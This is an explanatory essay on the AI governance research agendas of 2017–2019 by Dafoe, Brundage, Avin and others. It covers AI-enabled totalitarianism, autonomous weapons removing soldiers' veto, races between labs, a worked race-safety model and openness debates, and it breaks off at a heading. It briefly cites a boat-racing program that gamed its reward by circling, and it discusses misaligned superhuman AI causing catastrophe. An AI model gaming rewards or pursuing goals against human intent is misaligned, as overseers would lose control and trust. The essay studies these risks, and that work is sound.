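# AI governance research agendas of 2017–2019 and their treatment of power and misuse

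## What were the AI governance agendas of 2017–2019?

Between 2017 and 2019 a small group of researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford, wrote the first research agendas on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In a research agenda, authors list and sort the questions they consider open and worth answering, point to existing literature and try to recruit people to work on those questions. They report few findings of their own. AI governance had few researchers and little literature in 2017, so newcomers had to start with documents like these to learn what the subject was.

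The broadest agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, tried to map the whole subject, from forecasts of technical progress to the design of global institutions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) focused more narrowly on people and organisations that might use AI against others, and added its own research questions. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short essay, argued that discussions of misuse and accidents left out another source of harm.

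From 2025, concern grew that a small group could seize a state by using AI systems in place of human supporters, or that people in general could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work. The agendas are now also useful as a record of what some of the field's founders expected about power and misuse seven or eight years earlier.

### Two Oxford institutions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, but it lasted nineteen. Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists worked there on the long-run prospects of humanity, with some protection from ordinary academic pressures. In its closing statement, FHI claimed a part in the early growth of AI alignment, AI governance, the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and effective altruism (a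 movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time).

A Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale in 2016, and a Governance of AI Program started at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Dafoe, who had previously researched the causes of war and peace, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI as the successor to both. GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates in its annual report for 2018, while Dafoe put the group at almost a dozen in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Its funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker that had just awarded FHI £13.3 million.

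Dafoe also recalled in that interview a conference at Asilomar in California, where several people remarked that governance work was where AI safety had been two years before. He attributed the lag to AI researchers being more likely to see the problem right away than social scientists and policymakers, who were further from the research.

Neither institution remains part of Oxford. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. GovAI said in announcing its departure that its status as an Oxford centre depended on a dual appointment, which the university ruled out, so it became an independent non-profit. When a reader of the announcement asked how a body co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, the answer was that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would step back from the decision concerned.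 By 2025 Ben Garfinkel, who had been at FHI since its early work on AI governance, had become GovAI's leader.

According to FHI's own chronology, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, called it one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

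### The sequence, 2017 to 2019

The history of these documents starts with "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop that Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The report by Brundage and colleagues lists thirty-six participants from universities, AI companies, think tanks and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not attribute it. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, they broke into groups to discuss how attackers might use AI, and then what defences might work. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable.

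Dafoe's first draft of his own, broader agenda dates from July 2017, and he presented the material to audiences before publishing it. His Stanford talk of 25 January 2018, *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe 2018), included much of what became the agenda's abstract and divided the field into the same three parts. By August, the talk's "reinforced authoritarianism" had become "reinforced totalitarianism", a change of wording that bears on power.

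Brundage, Avin and twenty-four co-authors published the Malicious Use report in February 2018, a year after the workshop. GovAI described the report as largely the work of GovAI and FHI, and said that more than fifty news outlets covered it.

Version 1.0 of the agenda followed on 27 August 2018. Dafoe sorted the field's questions into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do, how fast it improves and how hard it is to make safe, which correspond to facts such as the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers firms, governments, researchers and publics, who want different things and whose rivalry can hurt all of them. They correspond to the city's developers, residents and businesses. "Ideal governance" covers the institutions that people would build if they could cooperate, which correspond to the city's master plan.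 Most of the questions about who gains power from AI are in the politics cluster.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Its one contribution was the idea of structural risk, which is that AI can cause harm by changing people's incentives and surroundings, even when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

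### A small circle of authors

Many of the same names recur across the documents. The Malicious Use report had twenty-six authors, of whom seven gave FHI as an affiliation, four came from research centres in Cambridge and three from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. The others worked at places as different as Yale Law School's Information Society Project, the Center for a New American Security and Endgame, a security firm.

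Dafoe was one of the Malicious Use report's twenty-six authors. In his own agenda, he thanked seven of the others: Brundage, Garfinkel, Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn, Owain Evans, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. He also thanked Remco Zwetsloot, his co-author in 2019. Brundage and colleagues thanked Bostrom, Toby Ord, Jan Leike, Jade Leung and Owen Cotton-Barratt in the report, and Dafoe thanked all five in his agenda. Zwetsloot and Dafoe later thanked Brundage, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Page again, and acknowledged institutional support from FHI and OpenAI. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, was Toner's listed affiliation in the Malicious Use report.

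The three texts are not independent opinions, though the links between them are limited. Eight authors of twenty-six is a minority, and an acknowledgement proves only that somebody commented or talked. Dafoe wrote most of the agenda himself, and Brundage and his co-authors admitted to many unresolved disagreements. If all three texts omit some danger, that is evidence about one circle's assumptions, or about how its members divided the work, but only weak evidence about what scholars at large believed.

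### Readers, and the choice of extreme risks

In his preface, Dafoe wrote that he focused on extreme risks over moderate ones because his intended readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, including many in effective altruism and at the institutions that worked with his own. He discussed risks more than benefits because dangers often need attention earlier and markets are less likely to address them. Many people also feel losses more keenly than gains, so preventing harm does a great deal for their welfare. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean that extreme dangers were probable or that they were the most important ones.

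The systems Dafoe worried about did not yet exist in 2018. By his account, AI was then near or above human performance at translating, labelling images and recognising faces, but each trained system solved one particular problem and could not generalise as broadly as a person. The technology has since broadened enough that GovAI has made "general-purpose AI systems" the centre of its research.

Dafoe thought the change might come quickly. He cited a survey of AI experts whose median respondent gave machines about a 10 per cent chance of outdoing people at every task within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two. He did not rely on these figures, because the respondents had no record as forecasters. He asked readers to suppose that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming, and that with a big push it could have superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion,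 cyber-operations or AI research within six to 24 months. He defined the AI governance problem as preparing for that situation and for every other high-stakes consequence of advanced AI.

Two of the preface's disclaimers limit what readers can infer from the agenda's omissions. Dafoe declined to rank his questions because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. He also warned that the coverage was broad but superficial, and that some sentences summarised a large body of thought. A danger that gets one line in the agenda may have been discussed for years, so the length of a passage is a poor measure of how seriously Dafoe took its subject.

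### The basic terms

Dafoe distinguished two kinds of work towards beneficial AI, which he called AI safety and AI governance. AI safety, in his usage, is technical research on building AI systems that behave as intended. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended), robustness (keeping it from failing catastrophically when errors or new circumstances arise) and interpretability (giving people some insight into its behaviour). AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions under which people build and use AI. Dafoe suggested that the two categories could cover all the work needed for beneficial AI without overlapping. This division may have made it easier for technical researchers to leave questions of power to others.

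The agenda concerns transformative AI, meaning advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Some writers reserved "transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and others applied it to the ordinary reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe deliberately chose a definition between these. He wanted to include large effects short of a revolution, partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them.

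Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to harm others, such as releasing a forged video to disrupt an election. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and acknowledged that readers might draw the boundary elsewhere.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of a self-driving car that misunderstands its environment and crashes. In his earlier agenda, Dafoe attributed such failures to systems being "too dumb" and expected more advanced systems to fail by being "too clever", reaching their targets in ways nobody wanted. His examples included a boat-racing program that collected its reward by driving in circles.

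Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check. It does not fit neatly under misuse or accident. A ruler may gain such control by using AI against the population, but a company may also gain it by selling a better product than its rivals, without malice or malfunction. The closest term in the agenda is "robust totalitarianism", Dafoe's name for a repressive regime that AI makes hard to resist or remove.

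## How did the 2018 Oxford agenda expect AI to shift power?

Dafoe began the politics part of his agenda by claiming that AI "will transform the nature of wealth and power". He thought the change could favour whoever has the capital and authority to deploy powerful AI systems, such as elites, corporations and governments. He also saw ways AI could strengthen democracy, though he expected the most ambitious ones to arrive late.

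Allan Dafoe raised questions about power in all three clusters of the agenda. Under the technical landscape, he asked whether particular kinds of AI would centralise power or spread it, whether they would suit authoritarian or democratic governments, and which kinds would come first. He also used Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The politics cluster covers what governments, firms and publics might do with such advantages. Under ideal governance, he asked how institutions could resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of a majority, and listed existing safeguards such as fair elections, independent courts and federalism. He called this last cluster the least developed.

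### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, the first being robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and widespread sensors and digital records could shift power from publics to elites, "and especially leaders". He thought democracies would become vulnerable to backsliding, capture and consolidation, but did not say who might capture them.

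The next risk he listed was war between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI could give a state an incentive to attack early, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it. He then listed broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss. He considered this much more likely if companies and countries race one another, because safety work probably takes time and money.

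The fourth risk, value erosion from competition, could remain even if the world avoided the other three. Each competitor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what will keep it powerful and rich. Dafoe gave privacy as an example on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence*, around the time of the agenda's release. A country with strict privacy rules may struggle to produce a leading AI company, so it has a reason to loosen them. If its rivals do the same, every country may end up with less privacy than its people wanted, without gaining a lead.

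Dafoe had thought about this kind of pressure since he was a student. He told Wiblin and Harris that one case in his master's thesis was Japan under the Tokugawa regime, whose rulers rejected the outside world until Commodore Perry arrived from the United States wanting trade. He concluded that military and economic competition limit how far any group can build the society it wants. Yet the agenda has no section on value erosion. He came closest to the subject in his discussion of races, where he warned that competitors have strong incentives to trade away safety, transparency, accountability and democracy.

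Dafoe described all four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible, as pollution does. He believed the right institutions could radically reduce these risks and perhaps eliminate them. The comparison with pollution suits an arms race better than a tyranny. A factory owner gains nothing from the harm his pollution does to his neighbours and would stop causing it if he had to pay for it. But a ruler who builds a surveillance state wants control over the people he watches, and he may also control the courts and regulators that ought to restrain him.

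### How AI could change a government

Section 4.1 of the agenda, on forms of government, contains most of what Dafoe wrote about power within countries. He named six factors that AI could plausibly alter and that help determine how liberal and democratic a government is: how unequally people control wealth, and technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. He thought the subject mattered for extreme risks because it bears on the long-run future of democracy and on what global institutions are feasible. It also bears on the character of the governments likely to matter most in AI, such as those of China and the United States.

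Dafoe noted that people leave a trail of data when they search the web, write emails or carry a phone. He thought that surveillance combining this data with face recognition and systems that detect emotions and lies could soon reveal a great deal about a person's behaviour, intentions and social network. Power would then move towards whoever could use the information, and he thought this would plausibly reinforce government authority "and thus authoritarian systems".

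That "thus" skips a step, since a government can become better at catching tax evaders without becoming less democratic. Dafoe came closer to supplying it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He said the fundamental problem of politics is how to build a "leviathan", an organisation powerful enough to govern, that does not abuse its power. Many countries have done fairly well at this by developing institutions that discipline the state, but AI would give the state much stronger tools of surveillance and coercion, and the institutions might not keep up. He thought totalitarian leaders could tighten their hold, weaker democracies could slide towards authoritarianism, and even fairly robust democracies might worry about shifts of power between groups. He thought companies might gain power too, and gave the example of an office camera that records whether employees are working and when they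 leave their chairs.

The agenda covers repression and persuasion in one four-sentence paragraph. Dafoe listed profiling, maps of social networks, surveillance, lie detection, large-scale persuasion and cheap autonomous weapons, and wrote that all of them could "radically shift power to states". A state could use these tools to monitor and disrupt groups that oppose it. He also wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers or personnel, who have historically been one check on leaders. Of the paragraph's claims, this one bears most directly on later worries about coups.

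A ruler who wants to crush a protest normally needs soldiers, who can refuse, so the ruler has to keep enough of them loyal and avoid orders they would find intolerable. Weapons that fire on command remove this constraint and much of the ruler's need to bargain. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that authoritarian governments had often fallen because the army would not fire on citizens, who might now lose "that protection of human decency". He added a condition missing from the agenda: the weapons would need a chain of command that does not run through a human being. If the ruler still depends on technicians to maintain and direct the machines, the technicians might inherit some of the soldiers' power to refuse.

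In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe agreed with Wiblin that all this required only a major state willing to build the capabilities, but added that where the public has power, it would also have to fail to defend itself. He also said that persuasion could contribute. Advertisers, he noted, already spend heavily on learning how to make a particular person buy a product or feel differently about something, and a government that could identify likely opponents and allies could send each of them tailored messages.

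Dafoe ended the agenda's paragraph on repression by asking researchers to map these trends and propose safeguards, but he proposed none there himself. He also wrote about a dictator who already holds office and wants to keep it, and did not address how someone outside the government might use the same weapons to take power.

### What might strengthen citizens

Dafoe listed several effects that could work the other way, and credited many of them to the researcher Carl Shulman. Personal AI advisers could help people take part in politics with better information and less effort. AI could also search social media for people who share a neglected political position and help them form a coalition.

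His most specific example concerned voting. In an American election, voting for a third candidate usually achieves nothing unless many others do too, so that candidate's supporters choose one of the two main parties instead. If each supporter could declare that they would vote for the third candidate provided 40 per cent of the electorate agreed to do the same, nobody would risk wasting a vote, and a candidate with hidden support might win.

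Other AI tools could help or harm. Automatic translation might let people cooperate across languages. Political filters could confine users to opinions they already hold, or steer them away from unreliable news and towards counter-arguments. Trustworthy lie detectors might make people more sincere, but Dafoe noted that they might also encourage self-delusion, since someone who believes his own falsehood is not lying.

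Even surveillance might protect citizens if its designers built it differently. People could use it to hold officials to account. With certain kinds of encryption, the police could search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the data, which would weaken the usual trade-off between security and privacy. Dafoe also wanted surveillance for purposes that give an authority more control, such as checking that states keep their agreements on AI and preventing anyone from building world-destroying technology.

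The timing of these tools matters as much as their number. Dafoe thought useful personal advisers might require AI close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason broadly across domains, so they would come relatively late. Face recognition, by contrast, already worked well. If he was right on both counts, governments would get better at watching people years before people got much help in responding. Dafoe did not draw this conclusion, but elsewhere in the agenda he asked whether AI that makes people wiser would come before AI that makes attacks easier. Some help could still come early, because translation, filters and tools for finding political allies don't require anything close to AGI.

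### Jobs, superstar firms and taxes

AI could also shift power through the economy, even without deliberate repression. Dafoe expected AI to replace middle-class jobs and noted that, on the trends of the time, the new jobs paid less. Labour's share of national income, the part people earn by working, was already falling. He thought AI would probably reduce it further, and that with human-level AI it "should become ever smaller". The rest goes to owners of capital, and capital is more unequally distributed than the ability to work.

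A made-up economy of ten people shows why inequality rises when wages make up a smaller share of income. All ten earn the same wage, and one also owns all the capital. If wages make up 60 per cent of income, each person earns 6 per cent by working and the owner gets another 40 per cent from capital, for a total of 46 per cent. If wages fall to 30 per cent, the owner's total rises to 73 per cent, even though nobody has taken anything from anyone else.

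Dafoe connected the falling labour share to "superstar firms", companies so far ahead that they have almost no competition. His examples were Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online retail. Such a company spends heavily to develop its service but very little to supply one more customer. More customers also bring more data, which improves the company's AI and attracts still more customers. A newcomer must pay the full development cost without the data. Dafoe told the Future of Life Institute that, for these reasons, AI services seemed to have a "natural global monopoly structure", although differences in culture or taste between markets could limit how far one company spreads.

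The market for AI services could become a global oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value. Countries without such firms already feared losing the most profitable part of the business. Dafoe asked whether a country like Canada could keep the returns on its investments in AI, or whether its talent would move to Silicon Valley.

Dafoe also described how competition between countries could weaken the welfare state. Governments need money to support or retrain displaced workers, and profitable AI companies are the obvious source. If those companies can move abroad, governments may cut taxes to keep them, and each cut puts pressure on other governments to do the same. He asked whether states could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to escape this "race to the bottom". He also acknowledged that the race might never happen, because AI companies may be too tied to particular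 places to leave.

In his sections on jobs and inequality, Dafoe did not ask whether a government would still have to listen to people whose work and taxes it no longer needed. He counted inequality among his six factors, but in the subsection on it he did little more than note the large literature on inequality and government and suggest that somebody review it. He treated workers who lose their jobs chiefly as voters who would make demands. He cited a study of 17 European countries in which people whose jobs were easier to automate favoured redistribution more strongly, and another of 15 European democracies in which exposure to automation was associated with support for nationalist and radical-right parties. These studies show that economic losses can change how people vote, but not whether a government would still have to respond to those voters.

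### Power between states

The gravest shift Dafoe described for nuclear powers was an advantage for whoever strikes first. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could still retaliate after an attack, so states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that AI might analyse satellite images and data from undersea sensors well enough to locate most of these missiles. Hypersonic missiles would shorten the time a government has to decide whether to retaliate. A state that could no longer rely on its hidden weapons might feel pressure to use them early, and its rival would know this.

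A state that expects AI to make a rival much stronger in a few years may prefer to fight now. Dafoe included such power shifts among the possible causes of preventive war.

Expectations about AI could also change who controls it within a country. Much basic AI research was open in 2018, partly because researchers want credit for their findings. Dafoe thought this could change if AI came to look catastrophically dangerous, or like a strategic military or economic asset. Governments might then "securitise" AI (treat it as a matter of national security) and close off research or take control of companies. He asked what legal tools governments could use to do this and how companies could respond.

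The mere belief that AI is strategic might be enough to start this process. Dafoe, Wiblin and Harris discussed Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin apparently made it off the cuff while praising schoolchildren's science projects, and according to Dafoe he also said that Russia would share its AI with others. News agencies and security experts focused on the one sentence. A government that hears this remark has to consider what Russia might risk for AI, even if the government itself doubts that AI is strategic.

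Short of war, states could support "national champions", domestic companies meant to compete with large foreign ones. Dafoe mentioned China's exclusion of Google and Facebook and the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google. He worried about a return to mercantilism, in which governments treat trade as a contest for national advantage. He expected security concerns to dominate, or at least heavily shape, these economic ones once AI offered a strategic military benefit.

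Rivalry abroad gives governments a reason to take more power at home, a link that Dafoe did not develop much in 2018 but raised in slides the following year. The slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019), list lessons from his historical work with Waqar Zaidi on attempts to bring powerful technology under international control. One lesson is that "secrecy and fear yields domestic power". The slides also describe a project on what influence the American government and AI companies have over each other.

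### How much attention each danger got

The agenda has 53 numbered pages. About nine deal with AI safety, six with international security, five with domestic politics and two with international political economy. Only about half of the pages on domestic politics concern forms of government, and the rest cover jobs, inequality and public opinion. These counts are rough because sections start and end mid-page and some pages are mostly footnotes.

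AI safety gets the longest treatment of these topics. Dafoe wanted to know how difficult safety would be because that affects which political arrangements are needed. He sorted opinions about the difficulty partly by how much safety would cost. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system, and on the hardest it costs more than the system itself. If safety is cheap, ordinary institutions may cope, but if it is expensive and rivals gain a lot from skipping it, the world may need more extreme arrangements.

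Dafoe explicitly named international security as a priority, which is stronger evidence than page counts alone. In his overview, he introduced it with the words "potentially most importantly". He told the Future of Life Institute that the race for AI was the most important issue to work on over the coming decades. His University of Oxford profile lists the causes of "great power cooperation and conflict" as his particular focus.

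Dafoe explained his reasons for that focus most clearly in a 2017 talk in Boston. He first argued that rare, enormous wars account for most war deaths, so researchers should not concentrate on the small wars that happen most often. He then reasoned that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. He offered these numbers as an aid to thinking and warned against taking them too seriously.

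Judging risks by a count of lives makes nuclear war and misaligned AI look more urgent than repression, because a tyranny can leave everyone alive and the count does not measure how badly they live. In the talk, Dafoe discussed races, the military balance and national champions, but not domestic repression, though he said he was leaving aside a range of near-term issues.

Dafoe gave repression more prominence when he spoke about AI as it already existed. He described surveillance and robotic repression to Wiblin and Harris as among the main dangers, and he devoted a substantial part of his answer on near-term AI in the Future of Life Institute's podcast to surveillance and control. In 2019, he listed "surveillance and control" as one of twenty political challenges from near-term AI, along with labour displacement, global oligopolies and shifts of power between states. He added that competition,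 especially between great powers over security, made many of the twenty worse. Over these years he seems to have considered domestic repression a serious danger, but he often classed it as a near-term one.

### The remark about short timelines

That habit may explain why Dafoe ended the paragraph introducing domestic politics by writing that "this set of questions" was "generally less relevant to short timelines", for example if AGI came within ten years. He gave no argument for this. He may have meant only public opinion, which he had just discussed, but the remark reads more naturally as a comment on all of domestic politics, since that is what the paragraph introduces.

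One defence of the remark is that societies change slowly. Companies take years to adopt a technology, displaced workers take time to organise, and voters respond later still. If AGI arrived in eight years, much of this would not have happened yet, and it would matter more who built the system and how carefully. Dafoe reasoned similarly about other subjects. He wrote that studying the order in which capabilities arrive would be largely unproductive if most of them came at once, and he considered a race to the bottom in welfare mainly a risk for "slow scenarios", in which other forms of transformative AI are many decades away.

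This defence works fairly well for inequality, jobs and public opinion, but it fails for surveillance and repression, because those dangers do not depend on AGI and are no less relevant if it comes early. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that extreme risks, including surveillance and robotic repression, could follow from the AI of 2017 even if algorithms never improved again and people only added more data, sensors and computing power. He also told the *Journal of International Affairs* that existing capabilities would create major governance challenges without any further technical progress.

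Dafoe introduced the agenda with a scenario in which a laboratory is close to a breakthrough. His list of the abilities it might develop began with lie detection and the mapping and manipulation of social networks, tools he associated with robust totalitarianism. If a government acquired them within two years, courts, legislatures and voters would have almost no time to prepare.

Short timelines also strengthen one of Dafoe's reasons for studying domestic politics, which was that it shapes the governments likely to matter most in AI. If AGI is decades away, the governments of China and the United States may change a good deal before it arrives. If it is a few years away, governments much like today's will have to deal with it, and how well their citizens can restrain them matters more.

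Some safeguards could be adopted in far less than a decade. A legislature could, for instance, require that a human officer remain in the chain of command for armed machines. Reforming a country's whole political system may take more than ten years, but that is not a reason for researchers to neglect these smaller safeguards.

Even if the remark were right, it would apply only to short timelines, a minority of the futures Dafoe considered. The AI experts surveyed gave short timelines only about a 10 per cent chance, and Dafoe wrote that more careful approaches pointed to similar dates. On those odds, domestic politics would keep its full importance in most cases. It would lose importance overall only for a reader who thought short timelines much more likely than the experts did, or who believed that research could do the most good if timelines were short.

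## Did its authors want control of AI concentrated or dispersed?

Dafoe and his Oxford colleagues wanted the benefits of AI spread widely, but they would accept concentrated control over its development if preventing a catastrophe required it. Dafoe wanted institutions that could protect people from misaligned AI and keep new technologies from creating extreme risks. He thought this might take centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects by an authority ready to shut them down. He wrote that several cooperating powers might manage this together, "but it may require concentration of power and authority". He then discussed how such institutions could resist totalitarian capture.

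He used "stabilisation" to mean enough control over technology to stop anyone from building something catastrophically dangerous. He described security, which includes stabilisation, and autonomy, which includes freedom and national sovereignty, as two crucial principles in tension. He asked researchers which stabilisation arrangements would infringe least on autonomy.

### Closed research and a global monopoly

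Dafoe considered secrecy as a safety measure because he feared AI races. He wrote that if catastrophe is more likely in a close race than in one with a clear leader, it would arguably be better for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. He asked whether a team could hold its lead by closing off its research, whether it would matter if that team were a state, and what alliances might help the leaders stay ahead.

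He also considered putting AI under an international body, and described four versions of increasing strength. The first would only set safety standards. The second, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, would also check whether states complied and authorise sanctions against those that did not. The third would have its own means of enforcement, so it would not have to rely on states to punish violators. The fourth would develop the technology itself, hold a monopoly on it, and be independent enough that the great powers could not control the body.

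Dafoe based the last version, the monopoly, on the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in 1946 to control the world's dangerous nuclear materials. He suggested studying why that plan failed. He considered the standards agency feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing", but he did not endorse the monopoly in the same way. He warned that its designers would need great care to reassure powerful states and to make sure the people running it were competent and well motivated.

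He went further in a short paragraph on other ways to escape a race, asking whether one or several competitors could stabilise the world unilaterally without risking catastrophe. He referred readers to the ideal governance cluster for the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon". But that cluster contains general principles and a list of constitutional safeguards. It never mentions a hegemon or explains how to judge whether a particular state or company is fit to dominate the others.

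Most of this consists of questions, and a scholar can ask about a world hegemon without wanting one. The questions were worth asking only if close races are more dangerous, and Dafoe could cite a mathematical model from his own institute as evidence that they are.

### Why a large lead looks safer

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

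A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. To overtake it, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so it can expect slightly less than *s* − *d* from winning. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

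*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, min(1, *d*/*e*), but leave out most of the algebra.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving its rival a reason to race, so the chance of disaster is 0.7. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.4. The rival then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind and just under 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to race. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the rival would get 0.35 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would cut its own precautions to win.

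| Leader's margin (*d*) | Chance of disaster at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, doubling the lead reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the enmity. The model therefore supports two very different policies: letting a single project get far ahead, or giving its rivals less reason to fear its success. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also recommended encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the number of competitors but leaves fewer people in charge.

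In their model, adding teams can increase the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 0.7 with two teams and 0.85 with five, because the best two of five tend to be closer in capability. With two teams, the chance falls from 0.7 to 0.55 if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Rivals who show each other their progress may therefore become more reckless, although secrecy also makes it harder for them to trust each other.

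The case for fewer teams has an exception. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weaker teams cut corners, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. More competitors can then make the race safer, if capability matters enough relative to risk-taking. Dafoe considered it plausible and important that a smaller lead means more danger, but he did not treat this as settled. He asked whether the conclusion was robust and cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

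### What the model does not count

This model counts only an unsafe AI as a disaster. If one team wins with complete safety and then uses its AI to rule everyone else forever, the chance of disaster in that race is still zero. The model includes the losing teams' unhappiness only as enmity, which affects how hard they compete, and it leaves out people who belong to no team. Although it can show that a leader with a large margin has room to be careful, it gives no reason to trust that leader with the result.

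The model also treats enmity (*e*) as an attitude that better relations can soften, but a rival may have good reason for it. If the winner would dominate the losers, *e* is high because losing is terrible. Binding limits on what a winner may do would then lower *e* and make the race safer. With a lead of 0.3, a credible promise to halve what the losers stand to lose would cut the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.4. So in this model, even someone who cares only about accidents has a reason to share power.

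### Open and closed research

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered who would hold power as well as whether the AI would be safe. He distinguished the control problem, which is essentially alignment, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. He then asked how developers would affect each problem by promptly publishing their code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

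On the control problem, he worried most about the last stage before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If everyone has the same algorithms, more teams will be close to the front. A team might need six more months to build and test its controls, or the safe version of its system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A team with a long lead can accept the delay or the slower system, but in a close race it may lose to a less careful one. Having more competitors also makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

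Openness helps with the political problem by making it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. This was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) described people's fear of concentrating the power to create AGI as justified.

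Bostrom argued that open research does not necessarily spread power evenly. Once everyone has the algorithms, the main advantages are computing power and data. Computing power costs money and governments can partly control it, so control over AI would roughly follow existing wealth and power. That may still be better than leaving control to whichever laboratory happens to make the crucial discovery. But if hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could concentrate power, because a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win. Bostrom did not know which situation was more likely.

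Bostrom concluded that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, the political effects of a tighter race seemed negative overall. He called the lower chance of a small group monopolising AI "attractive". But openness would also make a "singleton" (a world order with one coordinated decision-maker at the highest level) less likely, which he thought "might be catastrophic".

One compromise is to publish research now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Early openness adds less risk, since most of what a laboratory publishes today will have spread anyway by the time the race reaches its final stage. Bostrom noted that this compromise weakens the political argument for openness. If a company can stop publishing whenever it likes, its present openness doesn't credibly commit it to sharing advanced AI later, and so does little to reassure rivals who fear a monopoly.

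He was more confident about other kinds of openness. Developers could share safety techniques and tell outsiders about their goals and governance without publishing their code. Outside researchers could then help with safety and might notice mistakes that insiders had talked themselves into ignoring. They could also see what a project intended to do with its AI, though they might not be able to stop it. Disclosing capabilities would also help governments see when to take over a project. A takeover would bring the project under public authority, but it could also give a repressive state control of a dangerous technology.

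### Who would stabilise the world?

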